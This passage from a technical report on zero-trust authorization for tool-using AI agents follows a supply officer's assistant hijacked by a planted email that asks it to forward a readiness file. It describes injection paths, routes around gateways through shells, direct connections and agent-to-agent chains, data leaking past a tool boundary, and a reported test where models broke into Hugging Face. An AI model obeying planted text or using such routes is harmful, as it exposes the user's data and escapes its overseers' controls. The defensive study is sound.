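| Visibility and analytics | The record of tool calls and decisions | A baseline of normal activity and detection of departures from it |
| Automation and orchestration | The access rules and the software that distributes them | Consistent enforcement and fast response |

The table omits the model's context, which is everything in the prompt at a given moment, and the text that tools return. Both are data in the ordinary sense, but the data pillar's main controls limit who can see data and where it can go. A supplier's email about delivery dates is hardly secret, but it may cause the model to do something harmful, and neither encryption nor masking addresses that danger.

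The applications pillar is another candidate for covering the text an agent reads, since it includes vetting source code and libraries before anyone runs them. Text in a prompt can direct an agent's behaviour much as code does, which is why Greshake and colleagues compared reading it to running a stranger's program. But software teams can review code before release, whereas the emails arrive during the task.

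One passage in the strategy could be extended to cover returned text. In describing the needs of military targeteers, the Department of Defense says that its data is often "not fully vetted or secured from point of origin to use". Tagging data by origin as well as sensitivity would let a PDP treat a supplier's email differently from a record that the unit wrote itself. Stanton applies a similar idea to whole networks. A corps commander may accept the risk of using "dirty data" locally, but the data has to pass through a security appliance before it enters the wider secret network. Such an appliance could check a file for malware, but it would have much more trouble catching a polite English sentence that asks the reader to forward a document.

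### What officials have said about agents

In August 2026, Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, contrasted the old model of least privilege, or no access at all, with giving an agent everything it needs to operate independently (Breaking Defense, *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’*, 2026). His remedy starts with a common identity system that includes a kind of digital birth certificate for agents. The government does not yet have such a system across its agencies. The intelligence community planned to begin testing identity tools in the autumn.

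Cossa is right about the pressure to give agents broad access, but an agent can work independently without it. The officer's assistant can update delivery dates unsupervised and still have no access to the readiness file. The PDP needs the assistant's identity to distinguish it from the officer, but a birth certificate would remain valid after the assistant read the planted email. Cossa's other proposal, to enforce policy on fine-grained attributes so that each function gets exactly the data it needs, would do more to limit the damage.

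The same article reports that Adm. Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, regards human error as a condition to design for and sees need-to-know restrictions at the data level as a way to contain the damage from one mistake. His point applies equally well to models, because a restriction on the readiness file works the same way whether a tired officer or a tricked assistant tries to send it.

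Stanton's comments in November were about agents that attack from outside. OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing, and Stanton told Harper that the defences against such a system are the same whether or not it is malicious. That is reasonable for an intruder that has to get past the department's access controls. The officer's assistant already has access, so the unit needs rules for what the assistant may do with it.

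Stanton also wants the DoD to automate changes to network configuration and to conduct defensive operations "agentically", because people alone will not keep pace with AI-enabled attackers. Such agents would work on the control plane, so the NIST document's warning about attackers tricking an administrative agent applies directly to them. Stanton says the department must first simplify and standardize its architecture, because an automated change could otherwise have serious knock-on effects.

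The identity systems that all these plans rely on are still being built. In November 2026 DISA asked companies to propose a prototype for managing identities, credentials and access across the department, up to the secret level. Mitchell reports that the existing system's authorization models prevent it from evaluating identity attributes dynamically, and that the software connecting the services' separate systems causes "severe latency". Checking each of an agent's requests achieves little if the check cannot use current attributes, and a delay that a person would tolerate at login becomes unworkable if it recurs for hundreds of tool calls. Mitchell's account of the request does not mention AI agents, but DISA has not made the detailed requirements public.

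### The reported breach of Cloud One

In late November 2026 Reuters reported, citing five anonymous sources, that hackers had breached Cloud One, the cloud platform on which the US Air Force runs applications for personnel, pay, logistics and maintenance (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). One source said the intruders had exploited a software vulnerability to reach the control plane. Reuters could not establish who the intruders were, how far they got or whether they took data, and the Air Force declined to comment on the security of its systems.

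*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that Cloud One has a zero trust architecture and that the DoD has not officially confirmed the attack. John Kindervag, who coined the term "zero trust", told Bernstein that when a system described as zero trust fails, the cause is "a policy failure in some part of the process". He was speaking generally, not about Cloud One specifically, and his claim is hard to test because almost any failure can be called a policy failure afterwards. If the anonymous account of the attack is correct, the immediate cause was a software flaw, and the access rules may have been sensible.

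Neither report links the breach to an AI agent or injected instructions. The breach matters here because an intruder who reaches the control plane through a software flaw can change the rules without tricking any agent. The unit therefore has to patch and guard its policy components at least as carefully as the supply database.

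## Where to place the enforcement points

An access rule affects only the calls that reach a policy enforcement point (PEP). Before deciding where to put its checks, the unit needs a list of everything the assistant can do, including anything it can do without a tool call.

### Taking an inventory

For each tool, the unit should record the resource behind it, the credential it uses and everything that credential can reach. The officer's assistant might have this inventory:

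| Tools | Resource | Credential | What the credential can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail`, `send_mail` | Mailbox | The officer's mail token | All the officer's mail, and any recipient |
| `search_files` | File store | The officer's file token | Every file the officer may read, including the readiness file |
| `query_parts` | Supply database | A read-only account | Every unit's orders |
| `update_delivery`, `delete_record` | Supply database | A read-write account | Every record of every unit |

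The last row is the most dangerous case. The officer is not allowed to delete records, but the tool server's account is, so the database would carry out any call to `delete_record` that reached it.

A tool can also change after the unit has approved it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents on the container platform Kubernetes in which a gateway stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool's description and parameters at approval. If either later changes, the gateway rejects or quarantines the tool's server. The hash would not reveal new code behind an unchanged description, so the design also accepts only signed server software from an internal registry.

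The inventory then has to cover the other ways out of the runtime. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. The runtime's own code can open a file or a network connection, start a program that keeps running after the call returns, schedule a job, or delegate to another agent. Even MCP has operations besides tool calls, since a client can read a resource directly and a server can send requests back to the runtime.

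Organisations often don't know which requests their software needs to make. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (NIST SP 800-207A; Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) suggests observing current requests and then writing rules that allow only those. This is riskier with an agent, because the model decides for each task which calls to make. A month of logs may omit a call that the officer needs once a quarter, and may include calls that a planted email caused.

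### Five places for a check

| Place | What it can see | What it misses | How an action can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | The user, the arguments and the whole prompt, including earlier results | The current state of the resource, and side effects inside the tool | Code that acts without using the runtime's normal path for tool calls |
| MCP gateway | Arguments and results for every server behind it, the identity in the token, and earlier calls if it stores them | The officer's request, and any text that influenced the call | A tool server that the runtime starts on its own machine, or a direct network connection |
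| Tool server | Its own arguments, results and past calls, and the user if the token names one | Calls to other servers | Another tool, or a copied credential, that reaches the same resource |
| Resource | The actual records and operation, and the account that logged in | The tool and the task, and often the user | An account with too many rights, or a flaw in the resource |
| Network exit | The destination and the amount of traffic | Usually the user and, if the traffic is encrypted, the arguments and data | An approved destination that passes the data on |

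*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares six similar placements and finds a recurring trade-off. Moving a check from the model towards the resource makes its decision easier to enforce and harder to avoid, but leaves the check with less information about the task. This finding is a judgement from a literature review, not a measurement, but the planted email illustrates the trade-off well.

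The runtime has the officer's request and the readiness file in the same prompt, so a check there could link the `search_files` call to the later `send_mail` call. A gateway in front of both tool servers could do the same if it stored the earlier call. The mail system receives only a message from the officer's account to an outside address, which is routine. A filter at the runtime's network exit would detect even less, because the runtime connects to the unit's own mail system, which then delivers the message to the attacker.

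*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that the placement of the PEP does not affect security, provided that every call with side effects passes through it and the agent does not control the policy. In the paper's test, a check inside the application stopped a compromised model from changing a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. The argument holds if the PEP receives the same information wherever it is placed. In practice, moving the PEP often changes what information it receives. For example, a PEP that receives only the text of an email cannot enforce a rule about the readiness file.

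For the officer's assistant, a gateway seems the best place for the main check because it is outside the runtime and receives the arguments of calls to the mailbox, the file store and the database. The resources still need to enforce some restrictions themselves. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* deliberately repeats some of the gateway's restrictions at the Kubernetes API server, because the gateway can block a call earlier and with more context, but an agent cannot bypass the API server. The unit could similarly give `update_delivery` a database account that can change delivery dates and nothing else.

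### NIST's deployment models

Rose and colleagues describe four ways to deploy a PEP, and an organisation can use several at once.

- **Device agent and gateway.** Software on the requesting device works with a gateway directly in front of each resource. For the assistant, this means a component on the runtime's machine and a PEP at each tool server. It suits organisations that manage their own devices well.
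- **Enclave gateway.** One gateway protects a group of resources, such as old databases that cannot work with gateways of their own. An MCP gateway in front of all the supply tools fits this model. The drawback is that it may not protect each resource individually, and subjects may be able to see resources they have no right to use.
- **Resource portal.** Every request goes through a single gateway, with no software on the requesting device. This would suit agents that another organisation runs, but the portal has little information about the requesting device and attackers can try to overload it.
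- **Application sandbox.** An approved program runs in a compartment, and the PEP refuses requests from anything else on the machine. NIST's purpose is to protect the program from a compromised machine. With an agent the greater need is to protect the machine from the program, because the planted email is already in the approved program's prompt.

SP 800-207A applies zero trust to applications made up of many small services. It places PEPs in three kinds of proxy: an ingress proxy for requests entering a cluster of services, a "sidecar" proxy beside each service for traffic within the cluster, and an egress proxy for requests leaving it. For the officer's system, a sidecar beside each tool server would check calls from the runtime, and an egress proxy would limit which outside addresses the cluster can reach. The egress proxy can also present credentials on a service's behalf, so the service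 never has to hold them.

Chandramouli and Butcher want the enforcement infrastructure to be impossible to bypass, verifiable and independent of the application's code. A check written into the agent runtime isn't independent, so it should not be the only check. They accept that services authenticate each other once per connection, because authenticating every request would be too disruptive, and they mention connection lifetimes as short as 15 to 30 minutes. But they want the system to authorize the user on each service request. This separation of identity and authorization also suits an agent's session.

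Their sample rule lets one service use only the web method GET on one path of another service. That doesn't transfer directly to MCP, where calls to different tools can use the same method and path. The tool-name header from the July 2026 revision helps, but in an example from Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP*, the arguments remain in the body. A proxy that reads only the headers can refuse `delete_record`, but it can't distinguish an email to a colleague from one to a stranger. SP 800-207A mentions policies that examine the contents of requests but leaves them outside its scope, so a unit that follows it exactly still has to add checks on arguments.

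### Routes that avoid the check

Toyoda and colleagues measured the coverage of several placements. They replayed 15 fixed actions through real agent software, without a language model, and compared each control's log with the record from a sensor in the operating system's kernel. The actions used only four of the 15 paths, so they assessed coverage of the other 11 by analyzing the designs.

A gateway alone checked only the calls to tool servers over HTTP. Adding a default block on other outgoing traffic stopped both attempts to open a direct network connection. In another arrangement, a gateway and the agent software's own permission system together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, including writing files, starting processes and accessing credentials, took effect without any policy decision.

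A check in the kernel could in principle cover 13 of the 15 paths. ActPlane, the kernel control in the test, missed eight actions, including all seven tool calls, because it covers only the operations it has hooks for. Kernel events also contain file names and network addresses but not the tool or the user's session. A kernel check would therefore be a poor replacement for a gateway, but it could catch some of the actions a gateway misses.

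These gaps are less serious for the officer's assistant than for a programming agent. If the runtime has no shell and never runs code the model wrote, a planted email cannot easily make it start a process or open a new connection. The unit should still block outgoing traffic by default, because its inventory may be wrong. In several tests during 2026, agents reached live systems because they had wider access than the testers intended.

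### One approved tool, many actions

Suppose a developer replaces `query_parts` and `update_delivery` with a single tool, `run_sql`, which sends any query to the database. The PEP still receives one call with one argument, but the query may read every unit's orders or empty a table. Before allowing the call, the PEP would have to parse the query and determine which records it affects, and the database can do that far more reliably.

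A shell is harder to control. The command `python update.py` reveals almost nothing to the PEP about the program in that file, which may perform thousands of operations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a gateway cannot enforce policy on actions inside a code sandbox. The argument to a browser call may be only the position of a mouse click. The page determines whether that click opens a help page or approves a payment, and the browser may already be logged in as the officer.

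Narrow tools avoid much of this problem. `update_delivery` takes an order and a date, so a rule can check both, and no argument can make it delete anything. If an agent needs a shell, the unit must put further limits beneath it. *Agentao* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, first allows a call, denies it or asks for confirmation, and then applies sandbox controls to shell commands and file access. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, a sandbox that stops a command from erasing the disk cannot check whether the user's task authorizes a particular email.

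### Hiding a tool and refusing its call

A PEP can remove `delete_record` from the list of tools the model receives, and it can refuse a call to `delete_record`. Hiding the tool makes a mistaken or injected call less likely, but the planted email could name the tool, and the model might then call it. The list may also be out of date, because the Model Context Protocol project explains that the July revision lets clients keep a copy for as long as the server permits. A tool may therefore stay on the list after the officer has lost the right to use it. For both reasons, the PEP has to check the call even when it has hidden the tool.

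*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) tested how well models obey access rules that appear only in their prompts. The study used 507 tools in domains such as payments, identity and analytics, and 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent in one domain to use a tool from another. The tasks were split evenly among direct requests for the forbidden operation, implied requests, requests with false claims of higher authority, and requests that began with a harmless step. The models received between 71 and 182 tools at a time.

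Uppala compared three conditions. In the first, the model received tools from both domains and no guidance. In the second, the prompt also listed the authorized tools and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy removed the unauthorized tools before the model received the tool list. The unauthorized invocation rate is the share of tasks in which the model selected a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
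|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The middle column matters most, because in the first condition nobody had told the models that the tools were forbidden. The allowlist helped Llama a great deal and Qwen very little. Qwen did worst on implied requests, choosing a forbidden tool in 58% of them despite the allowlist. Haiku did worst on requests that claimed higher authority, choosing one in 22% of them. In one such task, a supposed chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

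The third column would be zero for any model, because a model that must choose from a list cannot choose a tool that is not on it. The proxy repeats its check when a call arrives, which would also stop a tool name that came from injected text, but the experiment counted selections from the list and did not test this second check.

The experiment also forced the models to call a tool on every task. In a second test, Uppala removed this requirement and gave each model 100 requests that its authorized tools could not satisfy. With only the allowlist, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The tasks were different, but the results suggest that forcing a tool call may explain some of Haiku's violations. On 140 legitimate requests, the proxy did not block any authorized calls. Compared with the allowlist, filtering raised the success rate from 77.9%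 to 82.1% for Llama and lowered it from 60.7% to 48.6% for Qwen, while Haiku stayed at about 19%.

Uppala tried only one wording of the allowlist on three fairly small models, and assumed that the list of tools and the issuer of identity tokens are trustworthy. Uppala also worded the attacks as requests from the user rather than as text planted in material that the agent reads. The results are good reason not to rely on a prompt for access control, but they provide much less evidence about the planted email. That attack needs only `search_files` and `send_mail`, and the proxy would leave both on the list if the officer's assistant is authorized to use them.

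### Checking the request and the response

A design from August 2026 also controls what comes back from a permitted call. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, place what they call a trusted tool boundary between the agent and the systems it uses. If the officer's assistant called `query_parts` through it, the call would go through these steps:

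1. The platform attaches the agent's identity to the call, separately from the arguments that the model wrote, so the model cannot choose which policy applies.
2. A connector translates the call into an action, a resource, and the records and fields involved.
3. The boundary applies the policy of the data's owner, which sets the most that any agent may do. The agent's own policy can narrow that grant but not widen it. The result is to permit the call, deny it, or hold it for a decision outside the agent.
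4. If the policy permits the call, the boundary can still narrow it, for example to the unit's own orders. It then sends the request with a credential that the agent never receives.
5. Before the response reaches the model, the boundary removes forbidden records and fields and masks sensitive text.

The researchers, who work for the data company Redpanda, tested a simplified version on 71 tasks with imitations of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They used four models and ran 3,621 trials across all configurations. A trial failed if protected data entered the model's context, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change took effect.

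With six data-handling rules in the prompt, agents failed in 57.6% of trials. Adding the boundary reduced this to 0.2%. With each group of related tasks weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). On their own, the prompt rules cut exact disclosures in the final answer from 27.5% to 3.7%, but they reduced the share of trials in which protected data entered the context only from 55.1% to 52.1%.

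Another comparison, on one model, bears directly on per-request authorization. Controls that could refuse a call, narrow a query or drop whole records prevented failure in 46.7% of trials. Removing fields from the permitted records as well raised the figure to 69.4%. Masking whole fields and guarding writes raised it to 88.6%, and also masking sensitive patterns in free text raised it to 100%. In these tasks, deciding which calls and records to allow was not enough, because many permitted records contained something the agent should not have.

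The boundary also prevented some work. In one AI judge's ratings, agents fulfilled 79.1% of tasks without it and 60.9% with it, although some of those tasks asked for forbidden operations. Completions that were both useful and safe rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. Only five of the 71 tasks involved calls that should pass unchanged, which is too few to show how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work.

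Some information got through the boundary. In four trials, the agent reconstructed a protected email address from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another, an agent searched a hidden email field for different names and learned from the number of matching rows whether each name appeared in it. This worked because the boundary hid the field from the agent, but the database still used it to answer queries.

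The evaluation is strong evidence that a boundary can enforce a well-written policy, but the policy and connectors were written for these systems. Existing tools would be harder to cover because enforcement depends on knowing which fields a response contains. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers had a declared output structure. They also tested ordinary HTTP calls, not MCP. The readiness file would be particularly hard to cover because it is mostly prose, and pattern masking may miss some of what it should hide.

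### Delay, failure and logs

Every check adds delay. Uppala measured a median delay of 1.5 milliseconds inside the proxy and 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, mostly from a database lookup. These figures are for listing tools on a single local machine, so they are only a rough guide to how long deciding on a call would take. Over 300 calls, decisions of 3 milliseconds each would add less than a second, while 100-millisecond trips to a distant PDP would add 30 seconds. Uppala estimates that the model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds per response, so even the slower check might be tolerable.

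A nearby PEP with its own copy of the rules avoids most of the trips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a sidecar that applies local rules and forwards calls to a central gateway for rules that concern several agents. A central gateway alone is easier to run and audit, but its failure stops every agent. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend a separate control plane for each cluster for a similar reason, and note that a single shared one is impossible in many government settings, such as networks with no outside connection. A PEP with a local copy may keep allowing something that the central policy has since forbidden, so the copies should expire quickly.

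If the PEP has no valid rules and cannot reach the PDP, it should refuse the call. This follows from NIST's principle that resources communicate only with the approval of the policy components, and Millstone and colleagues apply it to any failure in identifying the agent, loading the policy or evaluating it. The PEP should also refuse a held call that nobody approves in time. An attacker who overloads the PDP can therefore stop the assistant from working, which is why Rose and colleagues suggest running the policy components in several locations. For delivery dates, a few hours' delay is better than an unchecked call. Calls that only read data should not be exempt, because fetching the readiness file is one of them.

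Each entry in the PEP's log should include an identifier that links all the calls in a task. However, a gateway doesn't log actions that bypass it, so a clean log is weak evidence that nothing happened. Toyoda and colleagues check a control's log against the kernel's record. Before each run, they also send a call that the policy must deny, and continue only once the control has refused it and logged the refusal. The unit could do the same after every change to its rules or tools, for example by calling `delete_record` on a dummy order.

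The logs need protection as well. If the assistant tries to send the contents of the readiness file to a stranger, a complete record of the refused call will include those contents, so anyone who can read the log can read them.

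## Whose authority the agent uses

In the example, we have mostly assumed that the assistant has the same rights as the supply officer, but two of the database tools in the inventory use a much more powerful account. A PEP can apply the officer's limits only if it can determine that a call is made on the officer's behalf, and some common ways of connecting an agent to a database lose that information.

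### The confused deputy

The problem long predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Anyone running it could name a file to receive debugging output. It also collected statistics about the programs it translated and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

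SYSX also contained the company's billing file. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority, the user's rights and its own licence. The compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence. Having the compiler check file names would not have solved the problem, because users sometimes had good reason to send output to another directory and SYSX contained other sensitive files. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed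 more than two.

Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler send its output there.

By this standard, an order number in a call to `update_delivery` identifies a record but does not show that anyone has the right to change it.

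### Three ways to give the assistant rights

In the first arrangement, the assistant uses the same **shared service account** for every user. This recreates Hardy's problem almost exactly. The tool server carries out requests from the officer's assistant with its own, much broader authority, so the database would delete a record the officer has no right to delete. The database's log would also name only the account, not the officer.

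In the second, the assistant uses **the officer's own credentials**. The database now refuses the deletion. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this as a common pattern and objects that nobody can then establish whether the person or the agent acted. The assistant can also reach everything the officer can. Millstone and colleagues point out that a person opens one record at a time and chooses what to take from it, whereas an agent with the same credential can go through every record.

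In the third, the assistant has **its own identity and its own rights**, and may do only what both it and the officer may do. If R(x) is the set of actions on particular resources that x is allowed to perform, the assistant's delegated authority is

R(agent) ∩ R(user)

Suppose the assistant also works for a records manager, so its own rights include deleting records. Suppose too that the unit has decided the assistant should not have access to the readiness file.

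| Request | Shared service account | Officer's credentials | R(agent) ∩ R(user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the readiness file | Allowed, if the account covers the file store | Allowed | Refused, because the assistant lacks the right |
| Delete an order record | Allowed | Refused | Refused, because the officer lacks the right |

The overlap is clearly the best of the three, but it is only an upper limit, and a given task may need fewer rights. If the unit lets the assistant read the readiness file to help with the monthly report, the file is in both sets, and an attacker can exploit that access through the planted email. The unit also has to decide what rights the assistant has when there is no user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent may alternate between acting for someone and acting on its own. An assistant that checks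 deliveries overnight needs a separate, probably smaller, set of rights for that job, and should not keep those of whoever used it last.

An old database may support only a shared account. The gateway can still apply the overlap before it forwards the call, provided nothing else can reach the database with that account.

### Why the user's authority is only a partial fix

At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler was also the attacker. Running the compiler with that person's authority would have stopped the attack, because they had no right to the billing file. In the supply officer's case, the officer is innocent and the attacker is a stranger whose text the assistant read. Running the injected call with the officer's authority gives the stranger far more power than they have on their own.

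Applied faithfully, Hardy's fix would run each call with the authority of whoever prompted it. A call prompted by the planted email would have almost no authority, so it would fail. But the model produces the call from a prompt that also contains the officer's request, and the runtime cannot reliably determine which text was responsible. Even an ordinary delivery update depends on both the officer, who asked for it, and the supplier, who provided the date.

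Capabilities would help somewhat. If the officer gave the assistant references only to this week's open orders, an email that named a different order would have no effect, but one that gave a false date for one of those orders could still work.

### Delegated credentials, step by step

To apply the overlap, the tool server needs reliable evidence of both identities. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most screens that ask whether an application may use an account, can provide it. An authorization server issues tokens, which software presents to a service to get access. RFC 8693, a 2020 extension, defines token exchange, in which software trades one token for another that suits the next service. For a call to `update_delivery`, an exchange could work like this:

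1. The officer logs in and the authorization server issues a token for the officer.
2. The runtime obtains a token for the assistant, using a credential of its own. This could come from SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities.
3. The gateway sends both tokens to the authorization server. The officer's is the "subject token" and the assistant's is the "actor token". The gateway also names the tool server and the rights that it wants.
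4. The authorization server checks that the assistant may act for this officer, and limits the requested rights to the overlap. RFC 8693 leaves this policy to the organisation, so a careless configuration could grant everything the officer may do.
5. The authorization server issues a new token for that one tool server.
6. If the PDP allows the call, the gateway attaches the token and forwards the call. The tool server verifies the token before doing anything.

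The contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "unit-authorization-server",
  "sub": "supply-officer",
  "act": { "sub": "delivery-assistant" },
  "aud": "supply-database-tools",
  "scope": "orders:read deliveries:update",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the officer, and `act` identifies the assistant acting for them. RFC 8693 calls this delegation. The RFC also permits impersonation, in which the token has no `act` field and the tool server cannot distinguish the assistant from the officer. The `aud` field restricts the token to one tool server, so if that server is malicious, it can't use the token to read the officer's mail. The last two fields are times in seconds and make the token valid for five minutes.

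The token identifies who is acting and sets the maximum access allowed, but the PDP still has to decide whether to allow each call. The scope in this token, for example, doesn't specify order 4471. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, for specifying permissions in finer detail.

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, including a thief. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) reduces this risk by tying the token to a private key. The software signs a proof with the key for each request, so a thief needs the key as well as the token. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens in September, which cover how to issue, verify and revoke them.

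The tokens should never enter the model's context, because instructions planted in an email could lead the model to copy one into a message. Even if the tokens stay in the gateway, `search_files` might find a credential in a configuration file or log, where NIST warns that people often leave them unprotected. A hijacked agent could also ask its user for a password through elicitation, an MCP feature that lets agents request more information during a task. MCP's documentation warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

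These measures make a token harder to steal, but the attacker who planted the email doesn't need to steal one, because the gateway will attach a valid token to any call that the PDP allows, including an injected call.

### When one agent calls another

Suppose the unit has a second agent that writes readiness reports and is allowed to read the readiness file. The officer's assistant is not allowed to read the file, but it can ask the reporting agent for a summary. The reporting agent exchanges its tokens for one that names the officer as the subject and the reporting agent as the actor, and the file store receives that token. The officer and the reporting agent are both allowed to read the file, so the store permits the read. The reporting agent then returns the summary to the assistant, which can email it to a stranger.

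The file store checked R(reporting agent) ∩ R(officer). To preserve the assistant's restriction it would have needed

R(assistant) ∩ R(reporting agent) ∩ R(officer)

Under RFC 8693, a token can record the whole chain of actors in nested `act` fields, but the recipient must base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's top-level contents. Earlier actors are listed only for information. The assistant's limits therefore apply to later steps only if the authorization server includes them in the scope of each new token. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* warns that identity, accountability and scope can all fragment in this way once a chain has more than one step.

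Some token formats enforce the narrowing themselves. Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System* recommends formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, in which each agent can add restrictions but cannot remove them. A Macaroon does this with a chain of keyed hashes. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

and each added restriction cᵢ replaces the signature with

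sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

An agent that receives sᵢ can compute the next signature but cannot work backwards to the previous one, so it cannot drop a restriction. The issuer, which has K, can check the chain by recomputing it. If the assistant's token excluded the readiness file, a token derived from it would exclude the file too. This works only if the reporting agent has to use the derived token rather than a broader one of its own.

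No token format preserves the origin of the request. The assistant received the planted email as text from a supplier, but the reporting agent receives a request from one of the unit's own agents, so it has more reason to comply. The boundary that Millstone and colleagues designed doesn't secure messages between agents. It governs a later agent's tool call only when the platform has attached that agent's identity to the call.

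### What attestation can prove

An attacker may have copied a secret key into different software, so holding the key doesn't prove which software is calling. Attestation addresses this by proving what software is running. In a typical scheme, a protected part of the machine computes hashes of the software as it loads, and signs them together with a fresh random number from the verifier, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The verifier then compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. An organisation could require attestation before it gives the assistant an identity, so that a modified runtime would not receive one.

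A correctly attested assistant may still be following the planted email, because its software is built to read text and turn it into tool calls. The email arrives after the check and changes no program file, so every hash stays the same. Including the prompt in the hash would not help, since each task produces a new prompt and the verifier would have no approved value to compare it with.

*Attestation is All You Need*, the proposal for shared supercomputers by Li and colleagues, uses "attestation" in a different sense, because its system, AEGIS, attests to the agent's behaviour. Before a job starts, AEGIS ties it to a signed profile of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes. Monitoring code in each machine's kernel records what the agent does and sends a signed report every second. A central verifier compares the reports with the profile and can slow the job, cut off its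 access to files, suspend it or end it.

On real hardware, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that the researchers had built, in three trials of each, after a median of about half a second. In a separate controlled comparison, a network filter, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four. Detection depends heavily on what the profile contains. A version that checked only file paths caught none, and the full system missed one attack when its list of known injection patterns was off, which is the default. AEGIS raised no alerts over 42 legitimate actions, but the sample is so small that the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

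This is useful evidence that limits on behaviour can catch a hijacked agent that an identity check would let through. The evidence is weaker for the officer's assistant, because AEGIS acts after the violation. By the time it detected the attacks, the agents had sent out a median of between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. The sentence "The unit has too few working trucks to deploy before March." takes up 59 bytes. A PEP that holds each call until the decision arrives would prevent data from leaving before then. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. If the profile lets the assistant read the file and email anyone, emailing the file's contents to anyone also complies with the profile.

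### The NCCoE's work on agent identity

The NIST project on agent identity, at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), may eventually settle some of these choices. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out the idea in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invited comments until 2 April. The paper consists mostly of questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation "on behalf of" a person, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. Another is how sensitive the result is when an agent combines data from several sources, and whether the user is entitled to it. Checking the overlap of rights cannot answer that, because it covers each resource separately.

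Booth and colleagues also ask which controls prevent prompt injection and which limit its impact once it has happened. The second question is sensible because an identity system can do much more to limit the damage than to prevent the injection. Besides OAuth and SPIFFE, the standards under consideration include Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and their attributes as a graph and has built-in support for delegation.

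The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST drew on them in its August post and concluded that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and rights, tied to the user or system that operates them. This is close to the third arrangement. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

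The project is at an early stage. The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists a draft project description as future work ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's new term for AI). The project is supposed to produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products, like NIST's zero trust guide. A unit deploying an assistant now, while DISA is still seeking its identity prototype, will have to configure the delegation itself.

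## Writing the rule that decides a tool call

A delegated token gives the PDP good evidence that the assistant is acting for the officer, but the PDP still needs a rule to decide whether a particular call may run. The rule is a function of what the PDP knows about the call:

decision = f(subject, action, arguments, resource, task, circumstances)

Here the subject is the officer together with the assistant, the action is the tool that the model requests, and the circumstances include the time and any current security alert. The function returns allow, deny, or allow with conditions. A condition might restrict `query_parts` to the unit's own orders or hold an email until the officer approves it.

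This is attribute-based access control (ABAC), which the DoD's data tags also support. The standard account is SP 800-162, NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, by Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014). In its example, a rule lets nurse practitioners in a cardiology department view the medical records of heart patients. A newly hired nurse practitioner needs only the right attributes to get access, so nobody has to edit the rule. A change to an attribute also takes effect at the next decision, which suits per-request authorization.

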